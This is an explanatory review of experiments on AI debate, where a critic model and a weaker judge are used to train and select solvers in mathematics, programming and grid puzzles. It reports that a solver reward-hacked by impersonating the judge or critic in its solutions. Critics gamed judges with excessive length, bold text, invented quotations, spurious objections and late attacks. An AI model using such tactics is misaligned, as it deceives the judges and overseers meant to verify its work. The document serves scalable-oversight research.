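In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. It solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

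In format A, the model earned a reward when the judge accepted its solution. In AB, the same model also played Bob, using a different prompt. The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each player's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

This kind of training risks reward hacking, where the model learns to get wrong solutions past the judge. This happened quickly in format A, where Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She began to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

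Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% in format A and 74.7% in AB. A model that Kenton and colleagues trained with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between A and that model. They put the probability that AB has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. The comparison also pools four debate runs with different settings, and only one run used the correct answers.

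After peaking, accuracy declined in A but stayed close to its peak in AB. This matters more than the two-point difference because when nobody knows the correct answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't stop training there.

### A critic who wins by writing more

In early experiments, Bob's critiques had no length limit. The judge favoured long texts, so the critiques grew until Bob won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for critiques that exceeded them. At the 150-word limit, Bob turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although Alice's accuracy held up.

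In the theory, the idealised judge is never swayed by length alone. In this experiment, the debate worked only if the critiques were short, but short critiques also prevented Bob from fully explaining subtle errors.

Bob's default prompt instructed him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, because agreeing with Alice lowered his reward. Some of his objections were to steps she had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

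Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. This can happen because the reward only has to favour correct solutions on average. If a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but Alice's solutions are still accepted more often when they are right. Kenton and colleagues think that the model could already solve most of the problems, and that this is why Wells and co-authors limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words).

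### Adding a rebuttal when the judge can't reason

In preliminary runs with the usual judge, ABA did no better than AB. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems alone.

This time, the rebuttal helped. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable longest in ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's solutions ranked in the same order for accuracy. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as the usual judge did with only a critique.

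In AB, Bob mostly bluffed by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. In ABA, Alice replied with capital letters and accusations, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had in AB. Kenton and colleagues call this a tentative reason for optimism about longer debates.

ABA did better than AB even though its solutions received less training. At each step, the researchers chose one message at random to train, so solutions received about a third of the training in ABA and half in AB. But the rebuttal also gave the judge more text from a stronger model, and the experiment did not control for this. Having Alice write an extra explanation without seeing Bob's critique would have shown how much of the benefit came from her answering him.

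The rules also made the judge's task harder than it is in the theory, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. A flawed solution can still end with the right number, so finding a false step doesn't settle the question. The judge might then have to solve the problem without help, which a critique is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Selecting solutions instead of training a model

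Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and selecting the ones the judge rated highest. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question.

In most of the main results, the judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution was correct. A solution's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes". The researchers then calculated how often the top-scoring solution out of 20 would be correct. Like training, choosing the top-scoring solution favours whatever the judge scores highly, including wrong solutions that look convincing.

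The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles about coloured grids; and miniF2F, a set of theorems that Alice had to prove in Lean. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved between 5% and 60% of the time.

On the programming problems, selecting from more solutions without a critique made the judge more confident, but the selected solutions were less often correct. On the grid puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critique countered the judge hacking on programming and Lean. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and the grid puzzles, but on Lean it reduced accuracy and made the judge more likely to accept Alice's proof.

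To test whether debate helped only because it used more text, the researchers raised the limit on Alice's thinking to the length of the longest debate with a critique and rebuttal. She wrote new solutions, and the judge assessed them without a debate. Debate still did better on programming and the grid puzzles, but extra thinking did better on Lean. This control doesn't test whether any additional text about a solution would help the judge, because the extra thinking went into writing the solution.

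Averaging also complicates the comparison between A and AB. Each A score comes from a single reading of the solution, while each AB score is an average over many critiques, which cancels out some of the judge's errors. A follow-up analysis posted below the results found that this averaging had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. One critique in one debate may therefore help less than the main results suggest.

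Two other limits are the small number of questions and the debaters' lack of a hidden scratchpad. Bob sometimes raised and withdrew several objections before he reached a real flaw, and by then the judge had reason to distrust him. But trends were similar on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on the grid puzzles.

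### A correct objection with the wrong number

One of Arcadia Alignment's examples shows how a critique can succeed without the judge checking it. The task is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. Alice's program uses a formula that matches the sample answer but is wrong in general.

A star with two arms of length one is three points in a line, and Alice's formula gives 6 for it. In one critique, Bob worked through this case and also got 6, which left the judge 59% confident in Alice's program. In another, he got 4 and pointed out that the formula gives 6, which reduced the judge's confidence to zero.

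The right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one end, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The walker uses one step to return to the centre. From there, it reaches the unvisited end in one step half the time. The other half, it goes to the visited end and back, which takes two steps, and tries again. Getting from the centre to the unvisited end therefore takes three steps on average. The second critique was right that the formula fails, but the number it gave was also wrong.

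Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample. The verdict was correct, but the judge had accepted a false calculation. If the formula had given 5, the same mistake would have led the judge to reject a correct result. Alice could then have used a rebuttal to lay out the sum in a few lines, though a judge that answers in a single word might not have checked those either.

### Removing the rebuttals

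Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, removed replies from longer debates instead of adding them. They measured how well judges classified solutions, without training or selecting anything.

In their format, Alice wrote a solution, and Bob decided whether he agreed and explained why. They then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches, one each per round. The shorter format stopped after Bob's opening, so the experiment compares AB with a debate that has four more speeches, not with ABA.

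The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. It therefore penalises judges who nearly always agree with Alice. For example, a judge who accepted every solution by Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378. The table gives the results for eight combinations of task and models, with the debaters' model named first.

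| Task and models | A | AB | AB and two rounds of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles: Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming: Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming: gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
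| Mathematics: gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The critique raised the score by 14 to 19 points in three cases and by 7 in another. In the other four, it changed the score by at most 2.3 points in either direction. The replies changed the score by less than two points except in the last row, where they lowered it by five.

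The researchers mainly compared the full debate with consultancy, in which Alice defends her own solution. The first five rows come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate beat consultancy in the first three, by 14.0 points for Gemini (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 22.7), 15.7 for Claude (6.2 to 25.8) and 14.0 for the larger Qwen models (10.5 to 17.8). In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, and both intervals include zero.

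With mathematics added, Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight. One of them, gpt-oss on mathematics, depends on the choice of baseline. The judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Alice's one-sided defence in consultancy had made the judge worse, and debate only returned it to roughly its solution-only score.

Some of the other gains depend on how well the judge does alone. For the larger Qwen models on programming, a simpler judge prompt cut debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3, and a stronger judge with the original prompt cut it to 3.3. The score in AB stayed at about 0.85 in all these versions, while the judge's performance without a critic improved.

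### How many verdicts the replies changed

The paper gives no confidence interval for the difference between the full debate and AB, but it reports how many verdicts changed. The replies changed one verdict out of 120 for Gemini, seven out of 119 for Claude and 36 out of 976 for the larger Qwen models. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, accuracy would have risen by less than one point for Gemini, six for Claude and four for Qwen. In fact, the changes largely cancelled out, and the error rate moved by 0.8 points in each case.

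Separate intervals for the two formats also overlap heavily. For the larger Qwen models on programming, the interval for the score was 0.818 to 0.872 in AB and 0.803 to 0.860 with the replies. These results can't rule out a small benefit from the replies, but they make a large one unlikely for these models and tasks.

With the smaller Qwen models, by contrast, replies made the judge more lenient on programming without making it better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Replies changed 132 of 988 verdicts, 104 of them from rejection to acceptance. The judge rejected a correct solution in 7.5% of cases, down from 11.4%, but accepted a wrong one in 14.9%, up from 11.1%.

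The judge could still reach the wrong verdict when a reply contained exactly the information it needed. In one programming debate, Bob's last speech pointed out that Alice's program fails when the input is 0. The judge described a special rule for this input that her program didn't contain, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

### When there is something to rebut

The results of the three projects look inconsistent at first. The table sets them side by side.

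| Experiment | Judge | Can Bob agree without losing? | Effect of further replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Reasons at length | No | None in preliminary runs |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | No reasoning, under 50 words | No | More reliable verdicts and more accurate solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Answers in one word | No, the prompt forbids agreeing | Better on programming and grid puzzles, worse on Lean |
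| Elasky and colleagues | Reasons at length | Yes | Almost none, except one drop of five points |

The theory predicts that a rebuttal is useful when a critique is false and the judge can't tell on its own. Much of the evidence fits this. In the projects by Kenton and colleagues and by Arcadia Alignment, Bob had to attack every solution, including the correct ones, so false critiques were common. Alice's rebuttals mattered most when the judge couldn't check Bob's claims itself.

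*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that when Bob was free to agree, he objected to a correct solution in only 0.8% to 1.7% of debates about grid puzzles and 3.0% to 10.7% of debates about programming. A rebuttal from Alice could therefore correct very few verdicts. Bob more often endorsed a wrong solution, in 7% to 20% of debates. Extra rounds help little in those debates because neither debater has a reason to look for the flaw.

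A reader of the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that a critic who is allowed to agree isn't an adversary, and that the setup is closer to an improved grader than to a debate. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Their null result is therefore weak evidence about rebuttals in a zero-sum debate, where Bob gains nothing by admitting that a solution is good.

A judge can be able to check a critique without being able to solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28.8%, yet both did well after a single critique. If Bob says that Alice's rule contradicts one of the worked examples, the judge can compare the two without knowing the right rule.

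It is less clear how often judges check independently. In the paper's review of correct verdicts, at least 78% showed signs of independent checking for each of the three successful pairs of models. With gpt-oss, the rate dropped from 67% in A to 16% in AB, then rose to 31% with the replies. The post, however, suggests that judges were often just following Bob. When he was wrong, the larger Qwen judge's recall on programming fell from 0.875 to 0.466, though some of this drop is due to harder questions. The paper's review covered only correct verdicts, so it couldn't measure how often a judge had followed Bob into a mistake. Claude Opus did the reviewing, and nobody had checked its ratings by hand.

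When Arcadia Alignment's researchers let the judge reason on the programming problems, accuracy rose in format A but changed little in the longer formats. The judge's lack of reasoning therefore can't explain all of their results either.

### Training compared with single verdicts

A reply that doesn't change the verdict in a debate might still affect training. If Alice knows that Bob will criticise her solution, she may learn to write one that survives criticism, even though no single debate would show this. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore limits its conclusion about rebuttals to verdicts at test time.

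The two projects on training reached different conclusions about whether Bob needs to improve along with Alice. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with an unchanging critic did no better than format A. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic with a suitable prompt was about as good as one selected for winning. The difference may come from how hard each method pushes Alice to exploit the judge. Over a long training run, she can learn which errors a fixed critic always misses, whereas choosing the best of 20 solutions only finds errors that the model already makes fairly often. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once Alice has learned to get past the ordinary one.

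### Who had the last word

Moving from AB to ABA adds a reply and gives the last word to Alice instead of Bob. The 2018 pixel experiment showed that moving last can help a debater even when the number of moves stays the same, so a benefit from ABA could come from the change of last speaker alone.

The Lean result may show a drawback of this change. A judge that answers in one word can't run the proof checker, and Bob can't respond to Alice's final defence. The rebuttal made the judge more willing to accept proofs and lowered the accuracy of the proofs it favoured, as expected if Alice could reassure the judge whether or not she was right. Elasky and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time so that neither could reply last, although the judge always read Bob's speech second.

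Comparing ABA with ABAB, in which Bob answers the rebuttal, would help separate the two effects, but none of the three projects did so. Giving Bob the last word can cause problems, because critics trained in a four-message format have learned to call a solution correct at first and then attack it in their final message, when Alice can no longer reply. With 20 replies to every rebuttal, Arcadia Alignment's method would also need about a million more model calls per question.
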